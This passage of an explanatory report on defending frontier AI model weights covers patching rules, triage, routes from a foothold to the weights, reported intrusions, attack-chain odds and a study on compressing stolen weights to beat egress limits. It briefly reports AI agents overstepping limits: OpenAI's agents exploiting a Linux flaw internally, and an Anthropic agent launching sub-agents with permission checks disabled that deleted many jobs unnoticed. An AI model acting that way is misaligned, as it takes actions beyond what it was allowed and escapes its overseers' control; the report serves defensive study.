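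FedRAMP is stricter than CISA about automation. Providers must assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise, and this covers flaws that CISA has not assessed. But FedRAMP is more flexible about the remedy. A provider may not have to install the full fix by the deadline if it changes its system so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or can no longer automate the attack.

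An AI developer that sells its models to federal agencies through a certified cloud service has to follow these rules for that service. But its training cluster and research machines, which may hold the same weights or newer ones, are probably outside that service. The developer has to set its own patching deadlines for those machines.

### Three flaws at Merrow

Suppose three flaws affecting Merrow, the fictional developer from the earlier example, become public in the same week, and its security team uses CISA's rule.

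The first flaw is in the VPN gateway that staff use to log in from home. The gateway has to be accessible from the internet, the flaw lets an outsider take full control without a password, and attackers can automate the attack. Merrow has three days to patch it, and also has to do triage if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.

The kernel flaw on the GPU servers in the northern data centre lets someone who already has an ordinary account on a server take full control of it. The servers are not accessible from the internet, and an attacker cannot automate the whole attack because it depends on getting an account first. If the flaw is in the catalogue, Merrow has 14 days to patch it. If not, the patch can wait for the next major upgrade, which might be a year away. In August 2026, CISA likewise allowed two weeks to patch a real Linux flaw that ComplianceHub.Wiki calls "useless to an attacker who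 has not already landed on the host", but only three days for a flaw in an internet-facing NetScaler server.

The last flaw is in Merrow's package registry, an internal server from which the company's other machines download software components. Anyone on the internal network can use the flaw to take over the registry, and the attack can be automated. Merrow has 60 days to patch it if there are no known attacks and three days, with triage, if there are.

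The registry's deadline depends on how the team answers CISA's question about control. That question concerns control of the vulnerable software, so a flaw that let an intruder replace a single package might well count as partial control. But if the GPU servers install that package, the intruder's code will run on the machines that hold the weights. None of the four questions covers which other machines trust the vulnerable one.

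### Are internal flaws ranked too low?

For most organisations, CISA's priorities are sensible in putting internet-facing machines first. Any attacker can reach those machines, and must get past them before using an internal flaw. Staff time is limited, and an agency with 100,000 computers that treated every internal flaw as urgent would be unable to decide which to fix first.

A frontier developer is in a different position because its most valuable files are on internal machines and it expects an attacker who will keep trying. From SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that the intruder may already be on the internal network. In that case, the kernel flaw becomes the next step towards the weights.

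Some internal machines would give an intruder more than the gateway does. Companies often run many virtual machines on one physical server and manage them from a central system. An intruder who gets into the underlying storage can copy the virtual machines' disks without logging in to the machines, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The machines' own access controls and monitoring would not stop this. The management system should never be accessible from the internet, so a flaw in it scores low on exposure.

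The KEV test also works less well for internal flaws, because a careful spy's internal attack is much less likely than a mass scan of the internet to produce the evidence CISA needs for a listing. A developer that waits for a listing depends on some other victim noticing that the flaw has been exploited.

A simple change would fix most of this. The developer could count a machine as exposed if it holds the weights or the keys to them, if it administers such a machine, or if it supplies software to one. The deadlines for Merrow's internal flaws then change as follows:

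| Flaw | CISA's rule, not in KEV | CISA's rule, in KEV | Counted as exposed, not in KEV | Counted as exposed, in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaw on GPU servers | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Flaw in package registry | 60 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

A patching deadline would help most with the kernel flaw. The Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July had been public for 15 days. A developer with a 14-day deadline would have patched it a day before the agents used it, while one that waited for the next major upgrade would have left it open. FedRAMP's assumption about automation would have a similar effect in theory, but a provider could easily show that a flaw requiring an account on the machine is hard to automate.

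The change takes little work if few machines are close to the weights, which is one more reason to keep the weights on few machines. There may be thousands of GPU servers, but they are mostly identical, so one tested update can work for all of them. Lost computing time is the larger burden. If each restart stops a training run for two hours and Merrow restarts its cluster for 16 flaws a year, it loses 32 hours, or less than 0.4% of the year.

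### What a patch leaves behind

Ivanti's Connect Secure gateways give employees remote access to their company's network. In early October 2026, an unidentified intruder took full control of one that had every update available for its version. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) describes the investigation by Volexity, a security company that monitored the customer's network. The intruder began running commands on the gateway on 3 October, and Volexity started investigating on 5 October.

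In that short time the intruder had copied part of the Windows network's account directory and the login details stored on the gateway. The intruder had also searched the directory for administrators' passwords and the keys that unlock encrypted disks, tried passwords on other accounts, and recorded passing login traffic. Volexity is confident that the intruder was preparing to move further into the network.

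Ivanti patched the main flaw on 13 October and, on 29 October, two others that the intruder had used, according to Clubic's *Ivanti livre les derniers correctifs pour les failles zero-day exploitées*. Installing the first patch would probably have shut this intruder out of the gateway. The intruder had installed no web shell or other malware and had to repeat the attack for every command, according to iTnews' *Attackers chain three Ivanti VPN zero-days for root access*. But the stolen passwords would still have worked after the patch, and someone with an administrator's password does not need to exploit a flaw in the gateway.

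The intrusion was hard to detect on the device itself. Ivanti provides a tool that checks a gateway for altered files, but the intruder changed code only in memory and restored the settings afterwards, so the tool would report no problem. The intruder also deleted the relevant logs. Volexity reconstructed the attack from copies of the gateway's memory and disk and from the records its programs left when they crashed. Volexity sells software for analysing memory, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such analysis is needed. But according to a security specialist quoted by SC Media, CISA also advised that confirming a break-in takes memory and network forensics.

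A "fully patched" system could still be vulnerable if it ran an older version of the software. Ivanti had found part of the main flaw itself and fixed it in the newest version in July, but it was still adapting the fix for older versions when the attacks began, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (2026). Clubic reports that the other two flaws did not affect the newest version either, so a customer who had moved to it in the summer would have been safe from the whole attack.

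Volexity has confirmed only one victim and thinks, with low confidence, that the intruder was a criminal rather than a spy. CISA set its deadlines according to its table. Agencies had to patch the main flaw by 16 October, three days after CISA listed it, and also perform triage. For the two flaws patched later, agencies had three days to patch one, again with triage, and 14 days to patch the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), even though the intruder had used all three flaws together on the same device.

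Attackers exploited zero-days in SonicWall's remote-access gateways for weeks before the flaws became public in July 2026, according to the title of Help Net Security's *SonicWall SMA zero-days were exploited weeks before disclosure* (2026). A customer who patched the flaws the day they were disclosed could already have had an intruder for weeks.

Spies usually go undetected much longer than most other intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time, or the time between an intruder's entry and its detection, was 14 days overall, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for their government. An AI developer with many remote staff therefore needs to check its new hires as well as its servers.

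An espionage intruder who got in a month before a patch and stayed for the median time would remain in the network for three months after the patch. The true median is probably longer, because the data leave out undetected intrusions. Victims were the first to find evidence in 52% of all the cases studied, and outsiders told them in 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, which extortionists have a reason to do but spies do not.

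Intrusions can also last longer than victims keep their logs. Many companies delete logs after 90 days. The median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days, so with 90-day deletion at least half of the victims would have lost the record of the break-in. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a program that gives hackers hidden access to network devices, lasted 393 days on average. A developer that wants to know how a spy got in needs well over a year of logs.

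### The steps of triage

CISA's guidance for the directive, as summarised by Inside Privacy, sets a triage timetable that starts when the flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Within two hours, an agency decides whether triage is necessary and how far the problem might extend, and sets up communications that do not depend on systems the intruder may control. It completes a report within 72 hours. The work in between has four parts, and their order matters.

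1. **Preserve the evidence.** The contents of memory vanish when a machine restarts, and installing a patch often means restarting it. A hurried administrator can therefore destroy the only trace of a break-in by fixing the flaw. CISA wants agencies to copy memory and other short-lived data first and then patch, both within 24 hours. If the machine is a virtual one, a snapshot captures its state.

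2. **Examine memory and traffic.** Investigators look for code in memory that does not match the maker's, and for connections that the device had no reason to make. The Ivanti gateway was using its own service account to search the directory for passwords, for example. They also check whether the intruder went on to other machines. At an AI developer, they would look at every read of the weights files since the flaw could first have been used.

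3. **Replace credentials and keys.** This includes every password, certificate and access token that the device stored or that passed through it. At an AI developer it also includes the keys that decrypt the weights, if any affected account could have read them, and the developer then has to encrypt the weights again. That protects the files against an intruder who has only the old key. It does nothing about a copy that has already left. Staff should shut the intruder out before they issue new passwords, or the intruder may simply collect those too.

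4. **Rebuild.** The safest course is to set up a new machine or restore the old one from a backup that is known to be clean. A backup from last month may not be clean if the intruder arrived four months ago. Restarting is no substitute, because some malware on network devices survives reboots and the usual clean-up, as Kutscher reports. If investigators cannot tell what is on a device, replacing it costs less than being wrong.

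In January 2026, hackers exploited two flaws in Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile, and their targets included the European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority. Ivanti told affected customers to change their credentials. In May, hackers were exploiting another zero-day in the same product, one that worked only for someone with administrator rights. Help Net Security's *Ivanti EPMM vulnerability exploited in zero-day attacks (CVE-2026-6973)* (2026) reports Ivanti's statement that customers who had followed the January advice were at much lower risk. Customers who had patched in January but kept their old passwords were still exposed.

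If traffic suggests that a weights file is leaving the network, the developer should cut the connection at once, regardless of the timetable, and collect evidence afterwards. Disconnecting a machine from the network leaves its memory intact, but switching it off does not.

Seventy-two hours is enough to decide whether a full investigation is needed, but often not enough to complete one, as the aeronautical case showed. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot establish the extent of an intrusion may have to assume the worst and say so publicly. For an AI developer, that would mean planning as if a foreign government had the model, with no way to get the weights back.

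### The cost of speed

On 17 November 2026 the NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, went down, and the agency told most of its staff to stay away. According to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outage followed an attempt to patch the PHP flaws, after which some systems did not restart as expected. The NSA said its most important capabilities had kept working and described the cause as scheduled maintenance.

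The NSA outage is a weak argument against hurried patching, although people now use it as one. The PHP patches had already been out for 27 days, and CISA's deadlines did not apply because the directive exempts national security systems. The NSA may have spent those weeks testing and still missed the problem, or it may have tested too little. Either way, the patches broke a large, well-funded network, so waiting does not by itself make an update safe.

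The other outages that week are even weaker evidence about patching. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had failures, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that officials saw no sign of a link between them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for.

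People who run large systems expect more such failures. In Head Topics' *AI Accelerates Tech Outages Amid Rapid Patching Pressures*, Joe Slowik of the data company Dataminr says that a couple of years ago a company might have had time to check a patch for a serious flaw, but turnaround times now "completely defeat the ability to do patch verification". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects more instability because patches have to be installed as soon as they are available. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, predicts about two bad years, after which AI will have helped defenders remove most common flaws.

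A developer can at least compare the risk of an outage with the risk of theft. Suppose that installing a patch without testing has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $20 million, and that three days of testing would remove this risk. Skipping the tests then costs $400,000 on average. If losing the weights would cost $500 million, skipping the tests is worthwhile when the three extra days would add more than a 0.08% chance of theft. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is useful because the chance of theft differs so much between machines. A flaw in the gateway that attackers are already exploiting could easily add more than 0.08%, while a flaw in the server for the staff canteen's menu almost certainly would not.

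The calculation leaves out a third option that is often better, which is to disconnect the vulnerable machine or switch off the affected feature, and test the patch while nobody can reach the flaw. Merrow could disconnect its VPN gateway for a day if it had a second gateway from another maker for staff to log in through. It could not do the same with the GPU servers, because the people who could exploit the kernel flaw are the servers' own users. It would have to test the patch on a few of those servers and then restart the rest in groups.

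Patching office computers automatically can free engineers to test updates for the machines that hold the weights. Most high-risk flaws are on ordinary office computers, which are suitable for automatic patching, according to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026). Qualys sells tools for this, but the advice is sound, because a faulty update on a laptop disrupts one person's work for a morning.

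## From a first foothold to the weights

Even a developer that patches quickly and checks every machine attackers may have reached will sometimes have an intruder on its network. The intruder usually starts on something of little value, such as a VPN gateway or an employee's laptop, and has to cross several other systems to get to the weights. Each of those systems runs software with its own published flaws, but the developer can stop the intruder at any of them without knowing how the break-in began.

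### From the office to the code store

No frontier developer publishes a map of its network, but large technology companies build theirs from similar parts. The office network connects laptops, file shares and meeting-room equipment. A known flaw in one of these gives the intruder another machine and perhaps the passwords on it. Segmentation should contain the damage. The developer divides the network into zones and puts a firewall between them that allows only approved kinds of connection. A sales laptop then cannot contact a GPU server, whatever flaws the server has. The weak points are the machines that need to connect across zones, such as the laptops of the people who run the servers.

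An intruder would gain more by breaking into the identity system, which checks who people are and issues digital tokens that other systems accept as proof. Most companies use single sign-on, so one login opens email, chat, code and much else. An intruder who exploits a known flaw in the identity system might be able to issue a token in anyone's name. Employees' security keys would not help, because the intruder would bypass the login they protect. A developer should therefore patch its identity servers as urgently as the machines that hold the weights, and protect the weights with a second check that does not depend on the identity system.

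Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI covered this part of the route at OpenAI on 25 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they began at the company's public discussion forum, which runs on another firm's software. They took control of the forum's server through an outdated image-processing component, then used a misconfigured single sign-on to pose as an OpenAI employee, whose account opened the company's private code store. To prove their access, they proposed a harmless change to the code, then stopped and reported what they had found. OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the break-in took less than 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI fees.

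Updating the image component would have closed the first hole. The second was a mistake in the settings, with no CVE number and no patch. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write the exploit for the image component after the older Opus 4.8 had failed. An unpatched component can therefore become dangerous just because a better model comes out.

Like Merrow's package registry, the code store matters because the GPU servers install software from it. Companies usually defend it by requiring a second person to approve every change and by letting servers run only software digitally signed by their own build system. The Hacktron researchers showed only that they could propose a change, and getting one approved is much harder. A known flaw in the code store or the package registry would be more serious, because it might let an intruder skip the approval.

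### Cluster managers, GPU servers and storage

A cluster manager is the program that decides which job runs on which GPU server. Whoever controls it can start a program on any server, including those with the weights, so a known flaw in the manager can be the shortest route to the weights. Developers should let only a few dedicated machines connect to the manager. They can also require services inside the cluster to verify one another's identity, so that an intruder can't send a command that appears to come from the manager.

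On a GPU server, a known flaw can expose the weights. The developer can encrypt the files on disk, but the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone with full control of the server can usually copy them from memory. Some newer chips can keep their memory encrypted even from the server's administrator, which helps if the developer has turned that feature on. Spreading a model over many chips offers little protection, because the fourteen chips needed to hold a 2.8-terabyte model fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers.

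An intruder can skip the GPU servers and go to the storage system, which holds the finished weights and checkpoints. A flaw in the storage software, or an account with the right permissions, would be enough. To protect the storage system, the developer needs a short list of accounts that may read the files, decryption keys in a separate system with separate administrators, and a log of every read.

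Rented clouds add machines that the developer doesn't control. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main commercial models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so copies of the weights are probably on hardware that several companies maintain. The provider patches the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, and the developer patches whatever it runs on top. The developer can only ask whether the provider has fixed a known flaw in the lower layer. Anthropic expects its defences to get harder to maintain as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document.

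### Why containers make kernel flaws dangerous

AI companies run much of their work in containers. A container is an ordinary program that the server's kernel isolates by controlling which files, memory and other programs it can see. From the inside, it looks like a separate computer. All the containers on a server share its kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel and a further layer of software between it and the hardware.

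A privilege-escalation flaw in the kernel lets an ordinary user become "root", the administrator with full control of the machine. This helps an intruder more on a shared GPU server than on a laptop with one user. An intruder who gets from a container to root on the server can read the memory of every other container, including one running the model, and may also find the credentials the server uses to connect to the cluster manager and storage. An intruder who breaks into a researcher's forgotten experiment could therefore use it as a starting point for stealing weights, even if the experiment has no access to them.

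In spring 2026 several such flaws became public in quick succession. On 7 May Red Hat, which sells one of the main versions of Linux to companies, published *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). It covers three flaws in the kernel's networking code, known together as Dirty Frag, that let a user with a local account gain root privileges. Two of them affected Red Hat's products. By the next day Microsoft was seeing a limited number of real attacks. Microsoft's *Active attack* (2026) warns that intruders can use Dirty Frag after getting in through remote logins, web shells, containers or accounts with few privileges. Microsoft notes that it also seems to work more reliably than older flaws of this class, many of which depend on winning a race against the kernel. Reliability matters to a spy because failed attempts can crash a server and attract attention.

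Red Hat still listed its response as ongoing on 21 May, two weeks after publication, though it later released fixes for all the affected products. Red Hat's support page for OpenShift customers confirms that OpenShift, its platform for running containers on many servers, was also vulnerable, including the hosted versions on Amazon's, Microsoft's and IBM's clouds. Customers of those hosted versions might well have assumed that the cloud provider had dealt with the problem.

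Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes Dirty Frag as one of a series of flaws, after Copy Fail and before DirtyDecrypt, that researchers disclosed within about two weeks. Each time, someone had found a weakness in one part of the kernel and then looked for the same mistaken assumption in neighbouring code. The post describes this pattern as more worrying than any one of the flaws. An owner who patched Copy Fail on the first day and restarted every server would have had to repeat the work more than once before the end of the month.

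A flaw in a different part of the kernel followed in July. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes how a user inside a container could use it to get out to the server and become root, despite SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what even privileged programs can do. The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. OpenShift was not affected this time because it runs on version 9.

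None of these notices mentions an attack on an AI company, though OpenAI's agents used a public Linux flaw inside the company's environment that same month. The best protection may be to keep other people's work off the servers that run the model. If a server runs nothing else and has no ordinary users, an intruder has to find a way to run a program on it before they can exploit a kernel flaw there. Where sharing is unavoidable, developers can put risky work in virtual machines, though this is somewhat slower and less convenient. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models try to break out of it.

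### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights and explained in February what each one is for. The August 2026 Risk Report contains the same ten as February's, judging by the list on rud.is. The last column of this table is an inference from how such controls generally work.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive systems | A slow theft |
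| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | A flaw that bypasses the approval system |
| Allowlisting of programs | Lets only approved software run on employees' devices | Misuse of approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages useless | A session that is already open |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems with weights | A compromised company laptop |
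| Cloud storage restrictions | Block writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Other ways of sending data out |
| Hourly re-authentication | Limits how long stolen cloud credentials work | An intruder who stays on the device and waits for the next login |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity | Machines that have to cross between zones |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Activity that looks normal or goes unlogged |
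| Network source rules | Reject privileged requests from unapproved places | Requests from an approved place |

Two-party approval, security keys, device authorisation, hourly re-authentication and source rules all govern how somebody requests access. They are good defences against stolen passwords, which the NXP hackers used, and Anthropic designed them all mainly against non-state attackers. But an intruder with root on a server that is running the model can read its memory without requesting access. Only segmentation, monitoring and the limits on where data can go would still hinder the theft. Anthropic's published list covers what it calls its notable controls, so it presumably has others, and the list doesn't include how fast it patches the kernels of its GPU servers.

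The public version of the August report also withholds the caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. Although it is reasonable to hide this from attackers, outsiders can therefore tell what kinds of control exist but not how well they work.

An allowlist blocks every program that the company has not approved, so malware fails to start even if nobody has seen it before. Ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as malicious, so new malware gets through. Allowlisting suits servers better than laptops, since a server that runs a model needs perhaps a few dozen programs, while a researcher installs new ones every week. Anthropic describes allowlisting only for employees' devices.

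Reducing the number of accounts with "standing" access, meaning permission that is always switched on, reduces risk. If an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each account in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one of 140 accounts being taken over is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or 76%. With 25 accounts it is 22%. People without standing access can still apply for access for an hour or a day, which leaves a record and gives a colleague the chance to refuse.

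Automated accounts matter too, and a developer may have far more of them than employees. The August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, rud.is reports. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so Anthropic learned of the incident from the missing jobs. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. Controls added since would very likely have prevented the incident. An intruder who had taken over the employee's account could have gone unnoticed by not deleting anything.

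### The hardening programme of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and put it ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It said that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its existing controls could not handle, and that it was adding infrastructure faster than a fixed security team could protect it. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

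The company reported these results on 31 August:

- fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before communicating
- the removal of old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services
- tighter isolation around the company's computing jobs
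- more monitoring on individual servers, to reveal unexpected behaviour as it happens.

These changes are in the right places. Five of the six apply to the clusters and the services around them, where an intruder would be close to the weights. The default block on outbound traffic contrasts with the aeronautical organisation's firewall, which let all such traffic out. Anthropic gave no figures, so it is unclear how many of its standing accounts it cut. It also acknowledged that the work had not covered its tests of new models, especially those that outside companies run for it.

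### The Cathedral intrusion

The programme did not prevent a break-in through the company's business software. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a scheme that invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses and pays them for what they find. Its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The Washington Post made the intrusion public on 26 October.

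They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and to contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

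Cathedral argues in its report that flaws in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the scheme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. Anthropic also points out that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, Inc. Russia reports.

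Both have interests at stake. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, has raised $160 million and gains from an alarming result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI startup Cognition, has no such obvious stake and reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better, but he also called connections to outside software a serious problem for every company.

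Most accounts agree that Cathedral's attempts failed for the first several days. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* relays Anthropic's version, in which the researchers tried Anthropic's own software and then turned to its suppliers' tools. TechRadar describes human researchers failing and AI agents succeeding. Anthropic's version suggests that its own systems are hard to break into. TechRadar's would mean that the time human testers spend is a poor guide to what AI agents can find. Both versions may be true.

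Infobae argues from this and the OpenAI cases that an AI lab is now two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that handles payroll and Slack with the same tools as any other business, and that the intruders got only into the second. Segmentation should work roughly that way, but the evidence that it did here is thin. Nobody has reported that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so the intrusion did not test the defenses around them. At OpenAI, the Hacktron researchers got as far as the private code store, which belongs to the model-building company if anything does.

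Patching would not have kept Cathedral out, because the suppliers had not yet written the fixes. If a months-old company can find new flaws in common business software within a day, a state has less need to rely on published ones. A senior Trump administration official told the Post that China was probably not far behind.

The stolen information would also have been useful to a spy. Messages about unreleased models show what is worth stealing and who works on it, and personnel files show who earns less than their colleagues. RAND lists bribery and planted employees among the routes to the weights, and an intelligence service would normally have to spend months collecting the information it needs for either.

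An earlier case on a supplier's system shows the difference between using a model and having a copy of it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The flaw gave them a way in for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors could use the model but not copy it, and they lost access when Anthropic closed the flaw.

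### The odds of a whole chain

Multiplying an attacker's chances at each of the four steps of a theft shows the combined effect of these barriers. Suppose that an attempt has a 30% chance of getting in, then a 30% chance of moving through the network and gaining privileges, a 20% chance of reaching the weights and a 30% chance of copying them out. These numbers are invented but not outlandish for a well-resourced attacker. The chance that all four steps work is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0054, or 0.54%.

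If each attempt has a 0.54% chance of success, a state that makes 50 independent attempts, about one a week for a year, has about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9946⁵⁰).

That figure holds only if every failure sends the intruder back outside. Real intruders keep the access they gain, and in Mandiant's espionage cases they kept it for a median of 122 days. An intruder who keeps the first foothold needs to repeat only the last three steps, and each attempt has a 1.8% chance of getting through all three.

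| What the intruder keeps after a failed attempt | Chance of theft within 50 attempts | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 185 |
| The first foothold | 58% | 58 |
| Every step so far | More than 99.9% | 12 |

Which defences help most also depends on whether the intruder keeps the foothold. If the intruder keeps nothing, halving the chance of any one step cuts the 24% to about 13%. If the intruder keeps the foothold, halving the chance of getting in lowers the 58% only to 55%, while halving the chance of reaching the weights lowers it to 35%. Putting the model on its own servers would then reduce the risk much more than patching the edge twice as well.

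The multiplication is also valid only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful in a network where thousands of servers run the same kernel and most systems accept the same login. If one kernel flaw gives the intruder both new privileges and the weights, the 20% step no longer applies. The chance per attempt then rises fivefold to 2.7%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts rises to about 75%. Two-party approval has the same weakness. If an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over each of the two accounts, the chance of getting both is 0.25% when they are independent, but close to 5% if one flaw in the identity system yields both.

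Attempts can also depend on the same weakness, which lowers the average chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose nine developers in ten have no way through, and each attempt on the tenth has a 5.4% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.54%, but the average chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is now only 9%, because every attempt on the other nine fails. At the tenth developer, the chance is 94%. A developer cannot easily tell which group it is in, and it can move from one to the other overnight, as owners of Linux servers did several times in May 2026.

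Detection does the most to improve these odds. An intruder with a lasting foothold, a 1.8% chance of success per attempt and unlimited attempts will eventually steal the weights. If each failure carries a 5% chance that defenders notice the intruder and remove it for good, the chance that it steals the weights first is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.982 × 0.05), or 27%. If defenders catch one failure in five, the chance falls to 8%. In practice, a state can start again from outside after being removed, with a better idea of what the defenders look for.

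## Keeping the weights from leaving

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to send them out of the network. Sending a file of several terabytes can take hours or weeks, depending on the connection. A developer can limit the connection's speed, which helps whether the intruder got in through a published flaw, a zero-day or an engineer's stolen login.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the cap. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending it out would take about 23 days.

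Those 23 days help only if the developer notices the intruder within that time. Mandiant's median time to detect an espionage intrusion is 122 days. To make the theft of 2 terabytes take that long, the cap would have to be about 190 kilobytes per second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line.

In software, the limit on outgoing data is a rule on a firewall, a gateway or the servers themselves. Many limiters work like a bucket that fills with permits at a fixed rate. Each byte uses up a permit, and when the bucket is empty, data has to wait. A bucket that fills at 1 megabyte per second and holds 10 gigabytes lets staff send an occasional large file, but it also lets an intruder send 10 gigabytes at once after a night with little traffic. The limiter can also count what each server sends and alert someone when the total is unusual.

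The physical capacity of a network cable limits how fast data can leave, whatever software the intruder controls. If the only cable out of a room carries 10 megabits per second, nothing in the room can send more than 1.25 megabytes per second.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has described its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other controls. Setting them up required Anthropic to learn what data was leaving, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. The company expected the limits to become tight enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty completing a theft unnoticed, even after compromising much else. The shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, adds that security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic's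 February 2026 Risk Report claims only that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. None of these documents gives the rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

### How small a thief can make the file

The 23-day figure applies if the thief sends the weights as they are. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a thief could shrink them first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and run fast. A thief can compress the weights much more and repair the damage on other computers after the theft.

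The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and builds a codebook, a limited set of typical groups. For each real group, the thief stores only the number of the closest codebook entry. A group of eight 16-bit weights takes up 128 bits, but the number of an entry in a 256-entry codebook takes up 8. The method then repeats the process on the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model briefly to recover its abilities.

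Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. They measured the loss with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column applies each compression rate to a trillion-parameter model copied out at 1 megabyte per second.

| Model tested | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score before and after | Time to send a trillion weights |
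|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 → 55.5 | 2.9 days |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 → 54.9 | 1.7 days |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 → 48.4 | 20 hours |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 → 65.5 | 4.4 days |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 → 61.2 | 3.3 days |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 → 48.5 | 2.2 days |

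The paper's headline figure is 16-fold compression with minimal loss. It is measured from 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each, as in the example above. At that ratio, the 2 terabytes shrink to 125 gigabytes, and the theft takes about 35 hours instead of 23 days. If the developer already stores the model at half a byte per weight, the thief can shrink it only fourfold, because the compressed file is the same size either way.

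The evidence for 16-fold compression is weaker than the headline suggests. It comes from the 1.5-billion-weight model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but the two results are hard to compare because the larger model got only 50 million tokens of repair training and the smaller one got a billion. Even a billion tokens is only about 0.01% of Qwen2's original training data, and a state with its own AI companies could use far more.

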